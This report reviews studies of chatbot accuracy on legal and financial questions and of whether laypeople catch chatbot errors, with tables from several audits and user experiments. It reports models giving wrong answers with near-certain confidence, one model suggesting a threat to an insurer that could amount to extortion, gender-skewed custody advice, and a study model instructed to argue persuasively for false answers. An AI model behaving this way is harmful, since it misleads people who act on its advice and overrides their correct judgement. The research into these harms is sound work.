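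The minor errors would seldom hurt anyone. One answer, for example, correctly said that a California landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection. The lawyers also graded the summary of the law, not the advice, so the 36% figure does not measure the share of users the answers would have misled.

Serious errors appeared in 24% of answers for Los Angeles, 37% for London and 46% for Sydney. Housing was the worst subject, with an error of some kind in 65% of answers, compared with 44% for employment. Every answer that cited the tenancy act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, contained an error, compared with 39% of those that cited Australia's national employment act. Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn less about the law of smaller places because less has been written about it online, though they did not test this.

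The models in that study are now two years old. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions about US law written by practising attorneys. The models could search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer passed only if it met every criterion on the attorneys' list and its citations passed a check. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with passing answers to 42.9% of the questions. Without search tools, its pass rate was 8.7%, so a chatbot's performance depends heavily on whether it searches before it answers.

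As in Saturn's test of financial answers, many answers that failed the strict pass mark were partly correct. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available marks. But across all the models, answers missed at least one of the most important criteria, such as the central legal conclusion, on 29.5% of questions. On another 4.3%, they met every criterion but failed because a link was dead or led to the wrong source.

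Chatbots look better on multiple-choice tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of 305 multiple-choice questions right. Its written answers scored 0.447 out of 1 on an automated measure of correctness. That score is not a pass rate, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but someone with a real dispute has no list of options to choose from.

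Misreadings of real law are harder to detect than invented cases. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested AI legal research tools on which US states may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting money from unemployment benefits. Some answers relied on statutes that instead allow deductions for child support. A claimant who looked up one of these statutes would find that it exists and does mention deductions from unemployment benefits.

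### Errors that only a lawyer would see

The 2025 Which? test included legal questions, but its overall scores combined law with three other subjects. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on legal problems drawn from 65 US court rulings on the unauthorised practice of law, which means giving legal services without the licence a state requires. They turned each case into a first-person account followed by three requests for help, and put these to 23 models. Four attorneys, who specialised in immigration, foreclosure or personal injury, then reviewed ten conversations each.

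The attorneys' main complaint was that chatbots answered before they knew enough. Some did not ask a car-accident victim about neurological injuries. The personal injury attorney said clients tend to talk about broken bones, so a lawyer has to ask about other injuries. When homeowners asked how to stop a forced sale, models from four companies suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy, which would halt the sale. The foreclosure attorney would first have found out whether the owner could afford to keep the house or would do better to delay the sale and find a buyer who would pay more.

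When asked about immigration, chatbots left out forms needed for a complete application, and officials could reject or eventually deny an incomplete one. One older model suggested threatening an insurer with a complaint to its regulator, which an attorney warned might count as extortion.

Forty conversations are too few to give an error rate, and some came from old, weak models that hardly anyone uses now. The attorneys had read the court's account of each case, so they knew which facts would matter. But their criticism of the foreclosure advice covered recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

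Escher and colleagues also counted how often the chatbots gave advice that courts reserve for lawyers, which they did in 58.4% of 26,910 responses. The count does not measure accuracy, so a response included in it may be correct. Newer models gave such advice more often. The rate for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, was 35.6 percentage points higher than for the older Claude Haiku 4.5, though the models differ in size as well as age.

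The chatbots referred the user to a lawyer or another source of expert help in 81% of responses. For a typical model, the referral rate fell by about 13 percentage points between the first reply and the second. Newer models seemed to refer people less often, but a trend that strong would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

### High-confidence errors in Indian contract law

An audit published in August 2026 measured how often chatbots are wrong while reporting near-certainty. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, who also surveyed law students, wrote 60 short disputes about the Indian Contract Act 1872 and related law. They put them to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI through the same websites and apps that the public uses. Each chatbot had to give a verdict, cite the law behind it and rate its own confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers defined the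 high-confidence error rate as:

High-confidence error rate = wrong answers with a confidence of 9 or more ÷ all answers

| Chatbot | Right, out of 60 | Wrong | Wrong with confidence of 9 or more | High-confidence error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 9.4 |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 46 | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 8.8 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 9.1 |

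Meta AI gave a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10 for all 19 of its wrong answers, so users had no low score to warn them of an error. ChatGPT reported the highest average confidence, 9.4, and was also right most often, in 88% of cases. If a score of 9.4 means a 94% chance of being right, its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1, but it was right in only 68% of cases.

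The rate depends on both how often a chatbot is wrong and how high it tends to score its own confidence. A chatbot that always reported a confidence of 8 would have a rate of zero even if every answer were wrong. The model generates the score as text, and it may not match any internal estimate of the odds that the answer is right. John and colleagues told the chatbots to act as a jurist equivalent to a judge of India's Supreme Court and to reach a definitive verdict, which probably raised the scores. They acknowledge this and say the results apply to that way of asking.

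Sixty cases also leave a wide margin of error. If they were a random sample of such disputes, the true rate could plausibly be 3% to 16% for ChatGPT, 8% to 26% for Perplexity and 21% to 44% for Meta AI. Meta AI was clearly worse than ChatGPT, but Perplexity's place between them is less certain.

All three chatbots did worst on the last ten cases, most of which involved a 2018 change to the law on enforcing contracts. John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments in the training data outweigh the new rule. The evidence for this is weak, because each chatbot got only one more case wrong than in the previous group of ten, which was about damages and contract terms.

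Under the amended law, a customer whose contractor breaks an agreement can hire a replacement and recover the cost, but only after giving at least 30 days' written notice. Perplexity incorrectly gave the notice period as seven days. A customer who relied on that and hired a new builder on day eight could lose the right to recover the cost. Meta AI, with a confidence of 10, relied on a 2022 Supreme Court ruling on whether the amendment applied to older contracts, but the court had recalled that ruling in 2024. A user who checked only that the ruling existed would have missed the error.

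Asking a model the same question several times may be a better way to judge its answer than asking how sure it is. Curran and colleagues put each of their questions to each model ten times. The more often a model repeated an answer word for word, the less likely the lawyers were to find an error in it. A user can roughly repeat this test by asking again in a new conversation, although a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

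### The parent's gender in a Czech custody case

Czech custody law does not distinguish between mothers and fathers. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots do. The researchers wrote two versions of a divorce scenario, one about Adam and Eve and the other about "Parent1" and "Parent2". They gave one parent at a time one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking, debt or violence, and asked four models how to divide the children's time. They ran each combination 20 times.

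On average, every model gave Eve more time when she had the problem than Adam when he had it. The gap was 3 percentage points for Llama 3.3, 4 for GPT-5 nano, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 17.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These are small or older models, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in the best current ones.

In the neutral version, Parent2, like Eve, had taken parental leave and earned less, which helps to separate the effect of the names from that of the circumstances. In one variant, a parent moved the children to Prague without the other's consent. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Adam 29% of the time and Eve 70%, but it also gave Parent1 34% and Parent2 65%, so most of the gap had nothing to do with the names. When the problem was violence towards the other parent, the model gave Adam 27% and Eve 68%, but either neutral parent got about 30%, so the name appears to have made the difference.

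That last result may reflect the order of the shares in the model's reply. If the model gave Eve about 30% but listed the other parent's share first, the recorded figure would be about 70%. Readers cannot rule this out because the researchers generally did not keep the full text of successful replies.

Harašta and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and descriptive. They ran no tests of statistical significance, and they discarded 386 of the 2,880 replies because these gave no usable split. If the pattern is real, users would find it very hard to notice. A father who settled for less time because of such an answer would have no reason to ask again as a mother.

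### Chatbots and lawyers on the same questions

Vals AI, which later produced Legal Research Bench, published *VLAIR* in October 2025. Unlike the British tests of financial answers, it compared AI answers with those of human professionals, who also make mistakes. It gave 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT, three specialised legal products and a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

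The lawyers scored 69% overall and the AI products 74% to 78%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the specialised products, which did better on the quality of their sources. Because the earlier study gave partial credit, its 80% is more comparable to the 85.4% of marks that Claude Opus 4.8 earned than to the 42.9% in Legal Research Bench.

Some of the gap between the lawyers and the AI products comes from how the study defined a good answer. The lawyers wrote shorter replies and lost marks for leaving out points in the reference answers, though they received fewer scores of zero. They also did better on four of the ten types of question, particularly those that required context or judgement. Companies could withdraw their products before publication, which may have made the published AI results look better, and at least one of the companies that remained is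 a Vals AI customer.

More importantly for consumers, the questions came from law firms, already contained the relevant facts and named the jurisdiction to search. Nobody could ask a follow-up question. The study therefore didn't test the ability to find out what a client's problem really is, which Escher's attorneys thought was the part of a lawyer's job that chatbots did worst. ChatGPT may well match a lawyer at researching a well-framed question but still help a worried tenant less than a lawyer would.

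### Compared with no lawyer

Many people can't realistically turn to a lawyer instead of a chatbot. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the US, reports that low-income Americans get inadequate or no legal help with 92% of their civil legal problems. The organisations it funds turn away 1.8 million eligible applicants a year, 49% of the total, because they lack the resources.

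In England and Wales, the government's *Legal Problem & Resolution Survey 2023* found that 9% of people with a legal problem got legal help, for example from a solicitor. Another 32% got professional help from someone else, such as the local council, and 44% relied on sources such as the internet, leaflets, friends and family. A separate 2023 survey, reported by Legal News Wales, found that 38% of people with a legal issue received no help.

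Cuts to legal aid are part of the reason. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) describes how a 2012 Act removed or limited funding in England and Wales for many housing, benefits, family and immigration cases. According to the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers there, people who went without professional help most often said they could not find anyone able or willing to give it. Unmet need was highest for family problems, at 40%. Family law was also the models' weakest area in Legal Research Bench, although that test covered American law.

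Many people who use a chatbot for a legal problem also use other sources of help. In a UK survey by the legal charity JUSTICE, about one in six people with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot for it, but Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* reports that only 6% had used a chatbot and nothing else. According to New Law Journal, chatbot users were more likely than others to go on to Citizens Advice or another advice charity. They were also more likely to be young, male and employed, and JUSTICE doubts that AI is helping the most excluded people.

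Whether a flawed answer is better than none depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For someone who would otherwise do nothing, following advice that is right 80% of the time is worthwhile on average if the harm from a mistake is less than four times the benefit of a right answer. A tenant who risks a £70 court fee to recover an £800 deposit is well within that limit. A migrant whose application could draw the attention of officials and lead to deportation may be far outside it. Escher's attorneys saw that danger in some of the immigration advice, and doing nothing would have avoided it.

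Escher and colleagues argue that it is not enough to assert that chatbots are better than nothing. They cite evidence that people who draft court documents with AI get worse results, though these people may have had weaker cases to begin with. None of these tests of chatbot answers compared how similar people fared with and without a chatbot. Escher and colleagues see more promise in specialised tools for simple procedures, such as clearing a criminal record, where the user's goal is plain and there are fewer ways to go wrong.

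## Experiments on whether laypeople notice wrong advice

Tests in which experts mark the answers can't measure how often users spot a mistake before acting on it. In several other experiments, laypeople read a mixture of right and wrong answers or talked with a model that argued for a wrong one. People who had only the text to go on were slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and many gave up a correct answer of their own when a chatbot argued against it.

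### Why the mistakes are hard to see

People usually ask a chatbot about a notice period because they don't know what it is, so they lack the knowledge to check the reply. Someone who has never read the statute would find one month just as plausible as two.

Without that knowledge, people judge an answer by how well it is written. This works fairly well with human advisers, because writing three orderly paragraphs about tenancy law takes some knowledge of it. But a chatbot can write them even when it gets the law wrong, as the results from the Polish exam showed.

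Users don't learn much from experience either. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that feedback on financial advice may come late and that many outcomes have several causes. A saver who pays too much into a pension may not find out until they fill in a tax return. A tenant who loses a case can't easily tell whether the chatbot's advice was bad or the case was weak. A policyholder who never makes a claim gets no feedback on the insurance advice they followed.

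### Recognising AI, preferring it and catching its errors

Researchers have measured three things that are easy to confuse: whether people can tell an AI model's advice from a lawyer's, which of the two they would rather act on, and whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Only the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones protects a consumer, because someone could recognise AI text every time and still believe every mistake in it.

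In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) studied whether laypeople can tell a chatbot's legal advice from a lawyer's, and which they prefer. They wrote 18 legal problems about traffic, planning and property, inspired by questions on a British legal advice forum, and collected a short answer to each from ChatGPT-4o and from a specialist lawyer. UK residents then read nine answers from each source and rated, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each.

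Fifty people who did not know who had written each answer rated how ready they were to act on it, giving ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second group of 78 also rated ChatGPT's advice higher, at 7.08 to 6.82. The preference was small, at most half a point, and another fifty people who were told the source of each answer rated the two about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. Perhaps more important for consumers, the average ratings were close to 7 or above in every group, so people felt fairly ready to act on advice from either source.

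Another 110 people tried to identify which answers came from a lawyer. Given one answer from a lawyer and one from an AI, they had a 59% chance of ranking the lawyer's as more likely to be from a lawyer, compared with 50% by guessing.

Schneiders and colleagues cannot say why people preferred ChatGPT's answers. Those answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against 170, but they scored as harder to read on a standard readability formula, and participants may have mistaken difficulty for quality. The preference was not necessarily a mistake, because nobody checked whether either set of answers was accurate.

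Some of the published examples are still worrying. In one, a council told a homeowner to put up a plain timber fence instead of a coloured metal one. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its colour or material unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build. In another example, someone asked about a ticket issued under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name and explained what the law prohibits, while the lawyer concluded that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. A layperson who saw only ChatGPT's answer would have had little reason to doubt it.

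The clearest evidence on whether people can catch errors comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 122 Americans answers from three models, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each person judged answers to 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects or general trivia. The researchers picked questions of varying difficulty, so the models' answers were wrong 37% to 50% of the time.

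They measured people's judgement with a statistic called the area under the curve, or AUC:

AUC = P(a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one)

An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, depending on the model. (The 59% in the test of lawyers' and ChatGPT's advice is the same kind of statistic, but there it measures recognition of the author. That the two figures agree is a coincidence.)

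At an AUC of 0.59, a user who doubted 30% of right answers would doubt only about 42% of wrong ones and miss the rest, assuming that the ratings of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve of the same width. The models' internal probabilities, which chatbots do not normally display, distinguished right from wrong answers better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. By the same calculation, an AUC of 0.75 would flag about two-thirds of the errors, again with 30% of right answers doubted.

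In a follow-up with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure the model sounded. People responded to expressed doubt, but they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong. Their AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was slightly lower with long explanations (0.54) than when the model gave only its answer and a phrase about how sure it was (0.57).

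Participants who overrode the model did no better than it did. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. The models were right about half the time overall, so participants had some sense of which answers were wrong, but they usually did not know the right one. Similarly, someone might suspect that a chatbot has given the wrong tribunal deadline but not know the correct one until they look it up.

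### More accurate, and too confident

Chatbot answers can leave people better informed on average, even though some are wrong. In an online experiment, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*) asked people ten yes-or-no reasoning questions each and how sure they were of their answers. On their own, people were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time. The five models in the study overestimated their own accuracy by much more, 20 to 60 percentage points.

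In a second experiment, people could revise their answers after seeing one from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1. Two of those models were about as accurate as the participants and o1 was slightly better, so roughly a third of the answers they saw were wrong. Participants' accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose more. Overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when people saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence.

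That can make a better-informed person worse off if they have to decide how much to risk. Sun and colleagues prove this in a theoretical model, and some invented sums show how it happens. Suppose a tenant can bring a claim that will win £800 if they have understood the law correctly and cost them £2,500 if they have not. The claim is worth bringing only if they are at least 76% likely to be right. Before asking a chatbot, they have a 66% chance of being right and believe it is 70%, so they stay at home and lose nothing. Afterwards the true chance is 72% but they believe it is 80%, so they bring the claim. On average they lose £124:

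0.72 × £800 − 0.28 × £2,500 = −£124

The same rise in accuracy would have been a clear gain if the costs had been smaller. Overconfidence matters most when people risk money on an answer, such as when they go to court or move a pension.

People who began unsure changed most. With the model's answer alone, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points and their overconfidence by 7. Neither rose among people who were already fairly confident. People's confidence on a question was almost unrelated to the models' confidence, so unsure people received answers of roughly average quality, which were more accurate than their own.

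AI can raise people's average accuracy and still lower it on the questions the model gets wrong. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Wharton School paper in which people tended to adopt AI answers without critical thought. Their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell significantly when it was wrong.

### An assistant that is always wrong

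Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people who can't judge a single answer might still learn over time which source to distrust. Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

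The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many participants switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

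| Assistant's record so far | Unsure participants, with feedback | Unsure participants, no feedback | Sure and right, with feedback | Sure and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

The unsure participants, 123 with feedback and 128 without, discussed a question on which they had been close to guessing. The assistant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. With feedback, people became warier, but 61% still followed the assistant that was always wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched anyway, given how unsure people were to begin with.

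The assistant had a harder task with the 203 participants who had given the correct answer, with an average confidence of 95%. It always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, 38% to 48% gave up their correct answer, and the difference could easily be chance. Another 217 people received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. Only 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, so most of the effect came from the arguments.

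The 67% in the table is the most relevant figure for chatbots that are usually right. These participants had seen the assistant proved correct four times, and two-thirds of them then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of when the assistant's advice contradicted it. More accurate chatbots may therefore lead users to miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

Participants showed some resistance to false claims. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that participants who had been very sure of their answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept the assistant's view when it was true than when it was false. For those who had been only moderately sure, the gap was about one point. Very few people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar tax rule will be very sure of the answer. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy on these questions,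 since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Resisting a false claim did not make people distrust its source. In the early conversations of the third experiment, participants who got no feedback accepted 81% of the assistant's true claims and 48% of its false ones when they initially disagreed with it. Yet those who had seen only false claims were no warier at the end. Similarly, someone who notices that a chatbot has recommended a savings account that doesn't exist may still believe what it says next about pension limits.

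Some false claims were hard for the model to defend. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine. When the model had to argue for day five, it conceded in 54% of conversations, because the arithmetic is hard to argue against. Eleven of the thirty questions never produced a concession. A wrong notice period is more like those eleven, since reasoning alone can't reveal that the statute sets a period of 30 days rather than seven.

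The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all conversations, the 263 people receiving advice ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with a human 65% of the time. This does not show that people trust chatbots more than lawyers, because the human advisers were other participants, often arguing for an answer they had not chosen themselves. But the experiment shows that being able to tell that an adviser is an AI does little to protect people, since 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly said afterwards that it was an AI.

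People also kept following advice they rated poorly. In the first experiment, participants rated the reliability of the always-wrong assistant at 2.5 out of 7 on average, but 61% followed it anyway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) separates trust, a state of mind, from reliance, which is what a person does and can also depend on factors such as a wish to save time. Polls about trust in AI may therefore be a poor guide to whether people follow its answers.

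### Following the label and ignoring good advice

In an early experiment with real payments, reported in *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found that people relied too heavily on advice merely because they knew an AI had produced it. They followed it even when it contradicted the other information they had and their own assessment. This often left them worse off and sometimes harmed other people too.

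*Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023) probably describes the same experiment. A player decides whether to keep a sum of money or give it all to a stranger. If the player gives it away, the sum triples, and the stranger either keeps everything or returns half. A player who gives £10 therefore gets back £15 or nothing, so investing pays on average only if the stranger is more than two-thirds likely to share. The player receives a piece of advice during the game, based on the stranger's past choices, and is told that it comes from either an expert or an AI. The game resembles a financial decision more closely than a physics quiz does, although no chatbot presents arguments for the advice.

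The label did not have the same effect on legal advice. People who knew that ChatGPT had written its answers scored them only slightly higher than people who did not, and with fifty people in each group, that difference is too small to mean much. The "lawyer" label is more likely to have helped, since scores were 7.30 with it and 6.74 without it.

People can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring accurate advice from a computer or avoiding it altogether, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice*, Ortner and Velthuis (2024) had people play rock-paper-scissors while an algorithm recommended moves. Players often used the recommendations too little, particularly after early errors, and those who rejected the advice tended to keep rejecting it.

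This seems at odds with the finding that people follow an assistant that is always wrong, but rock-paper-scissors players see the result after every round. In both studies, people became warier once they saw that the advice had failed. The players' behavior also suggests that people can overreact to early failures. A tenant who has caught a chatbot in one mistake might then ignore a correct warning about a deadline, and losing the claim this way would cost as much as losing it through bad advice.

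### Does training help?

John and colleagues, who ran the audit of chatbots on Indian contract law, also surveyed 380 undergraduate law students in India. In the survey, 53% said they only sometimes checked what AI told them, even though 79% said they had come across a case citation that an AI had made up and 82% knew that submitting one to a court could put them in contempt. Law students should be better than most people at catching legal errors, and they know where to look up a case.

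Students who had encountered several fake citations checked the most, averaging 4.2 out of 5 for how often they verified citations by hand, compared with 2.8 for students who reported encountering none. John and colleagues suggest that encountering fakes makes students more careful, which would fit the experiments in which people became warier after feedback. But checking more could equally be the reason some students found more fakes. Some of the 80 students who reported none may have encountered several without noticing, because they didn't look them up.

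The survey doesn't show whether training helps. John and colleagues report that 71% of the students had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI, but not whether the rest checked more often. They recruited a convenience sample, relied on students' accounts of their own habits and did not test whether anyone could spot an error. Training in the ethics of AI also differs from practice in finding its mistakes.

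In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants who rated themselves as more experienced in physics, logic or probability knew more at the start but were no better at resisting the assistant. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard about problems were somewhat better at resisting it. But few participants had advanced knowledge, so the study provides little evidence about how a tax accountant would respond to a wrong answer about tax.

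### How far the results apply to real decisions

Most participants received the same reward whether or not they were right. Schneiders and colleagues paid £9 an hour, Steyvers and colleagues paid a flat $5 or $8, and Jones and colleagues gave students course credit or paid online participants a fixed fee. Someone about to transfer a pension has a stronger reason to be careful. The experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues suggests that having money at stake is not enough to prevent overreliance, but the sums in such games are far smaller than a pension.

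People at home can check advice against other sources, but Jones and colleagues told participants not to use any, and Steyvers and colleagues told those answering trivia questions not to look anything up. The experiments therefore measure what people can tell from the text alone. A saver who opens HMRC's page on pension allowances doesn't need to be good at judging a chatbot's tone, but these experiments can't show how many savers do open it, or how often those who do would still miss an error.

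The errors were also more frequent than most users would encounter, and in one study they were deliberate. Between a third and a half of the answers in Steyvers and Sun's experiments were wrong. When errors are rarer, people may stop looking for them and miss a larger share. Jones and colleagues told their model to defend false answers as persuasively as it could. An ordinary chatbot that gives a wrong answer by mistake may withdraw it when the user questions it, so people may give in less often in everyday use than they did in that study.

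All the models in these experiments are now old. The newest was GPT-5, from August 2025, and the Steyvers experiments relied partly on GPT-3.5. Conversations with the assistants averaged little more than a minute in the first experiment, and many of the participants were students of about 21. A couple who spend several evenings discussing their retirement with a current chatbot might come to notice its weaknesses or to rely on it more.

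## Tests of warnings, cited sources, expressed doubt and refusals

A chatbot provider can link to sources, add a warning or word an uncertain answer as uncertain, any of which may help users notice errors. It can also have the model decline to answer, which keeps a wrong answer from reaching them. In experiments, links and first-person expressions of doubt modestly reduced reliance on wrong answers, while general warnings did little. People dislike refusals and some kinds of hedging, which gives providers a commercial reason to avoid them.

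### Explanations and cited sources

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. In principle, explanations help users because a faulty step can be easier to spot than a faulty conclusion, and links help by making an answer quicker to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both with 308 American adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They preregistered the experiment, recording their design and analysis plan before collecting data.

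Each participant answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The questions came from children's books of surprising facts, and one asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta answered four of the eight wrongly. Its reply gave the answer alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. Participants could open the links but not search the web. The table shows how often their final answer matched Theta's.

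| Theta's reply | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The differences between rows matter more. An explanation alone raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. When Theta gave both links and an explanation, most of that protection disappeared.

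Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer with no explanation or links, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask Theta, compared with 28% after one with an explanation. A lodger who reads a full paragraph on tenants' notice periods may likewise see no need to ask whether it applies to lodgers.

Whether a provider should therefore leave out explanations depends on how often its chatbot is right. Based on the figures in the table, if the chatbot is right half the time, users would get 52.6% of questions right with links alone and 51.5% with links and an explanation. If it is right 90% of the time, those figures would be 69.2% and 74.2%. So explanations would help an accurate chatbot's users on average, even though those users would catch fewer of its errors (23 in 100, rather than 32). This assumes that people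 would treat answers the same way if errors were rarer, but they may not.

Kim and colleagues tracked clicks and found that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links and about 20% when there were none. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may explain only part of the difference. In these cases, those who clicked still answered wrongly 63% of the time, although the linked pages were relevant and tended to be accurate.

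Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions. A provider could use software to find contradictions and point them out to the user.

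In an earlier part of the study, 16 people used the real ChatGPT to answer questions that included whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted the wrong answer in nine of them. Participants then tried again using suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. Their final answer was the same as before in 44 of 47 cases.

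Links would probably help less with law than with trivia. A reader can answer the Brazil question by glancing at a page of population figures, but a tenant who opens a housing act still has to find the right section and understand it. The chatbots that Curran and colleagues tested nearly always cited real laws but often misdescribed them. Linking to a misdescribed law might even do harm, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust in an answer they only weakly support.

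### Disclaimers

A disclaimer costs a provider almost nothing and can go under every answer, but it can help only if people read it and then check the answer or rely on it less. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people deal with AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the safeguards they considered.

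One of those experiments, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases to diagnose. After each diagnosis, the students read an argument for the alternative, attributed to ChatGPT. Half also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. Because they rarely followed the advice even without the warning, there was little reliance for it to reduce. The margin of error is also wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a change. The trial is therefore weak evidence about laypeople, who deferred to chatbots far more often in other experiments.

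Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, reported a more favourable result. They gave 400 Americans two logic questions from the entrance test for US law schools, which requires no knowledge of law, and asked them to estimate how many beans were in two jars. Participants answered, read advice from GPT-4o that might be right or wrong, and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. For a quarter of them, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem.

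On the logic questions, the reminder made people better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. It had no such effect on the bean estimates, perhaps because people could not verify a count from a photograph. It also did not significantly raise the share of logic questions that people finally got right. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a fixed message, but their participants saw the reminder only four times.

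Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them is not a reliable test. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a small exploratory survey in which 52 people read short passages on finance, medicine and AI and rated the disclaimer's influence from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.40 for passages with a bold disclaimer at the end and 3.12 for passages with no disclaimer.

Chatbots now give fewer disclaimers, at least about health. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers saying that the model was not a medical professional fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The count leaves out advice to see a doctor and any permanent notice on a chatbot's website, so users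 may still get those warnings.

Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted by O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, thinks dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about errors and use the product more. There is no comparable count of disclaimers in legal or financial answers.

More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people caught more errors after reading descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. A money chatbot, for example, might carry a warning that it often gives last year's tax rates. A reader could then check the rate in a minute. With only a general warning, they would have to check the whole answer or none of it.

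### "I'm not sure, but"

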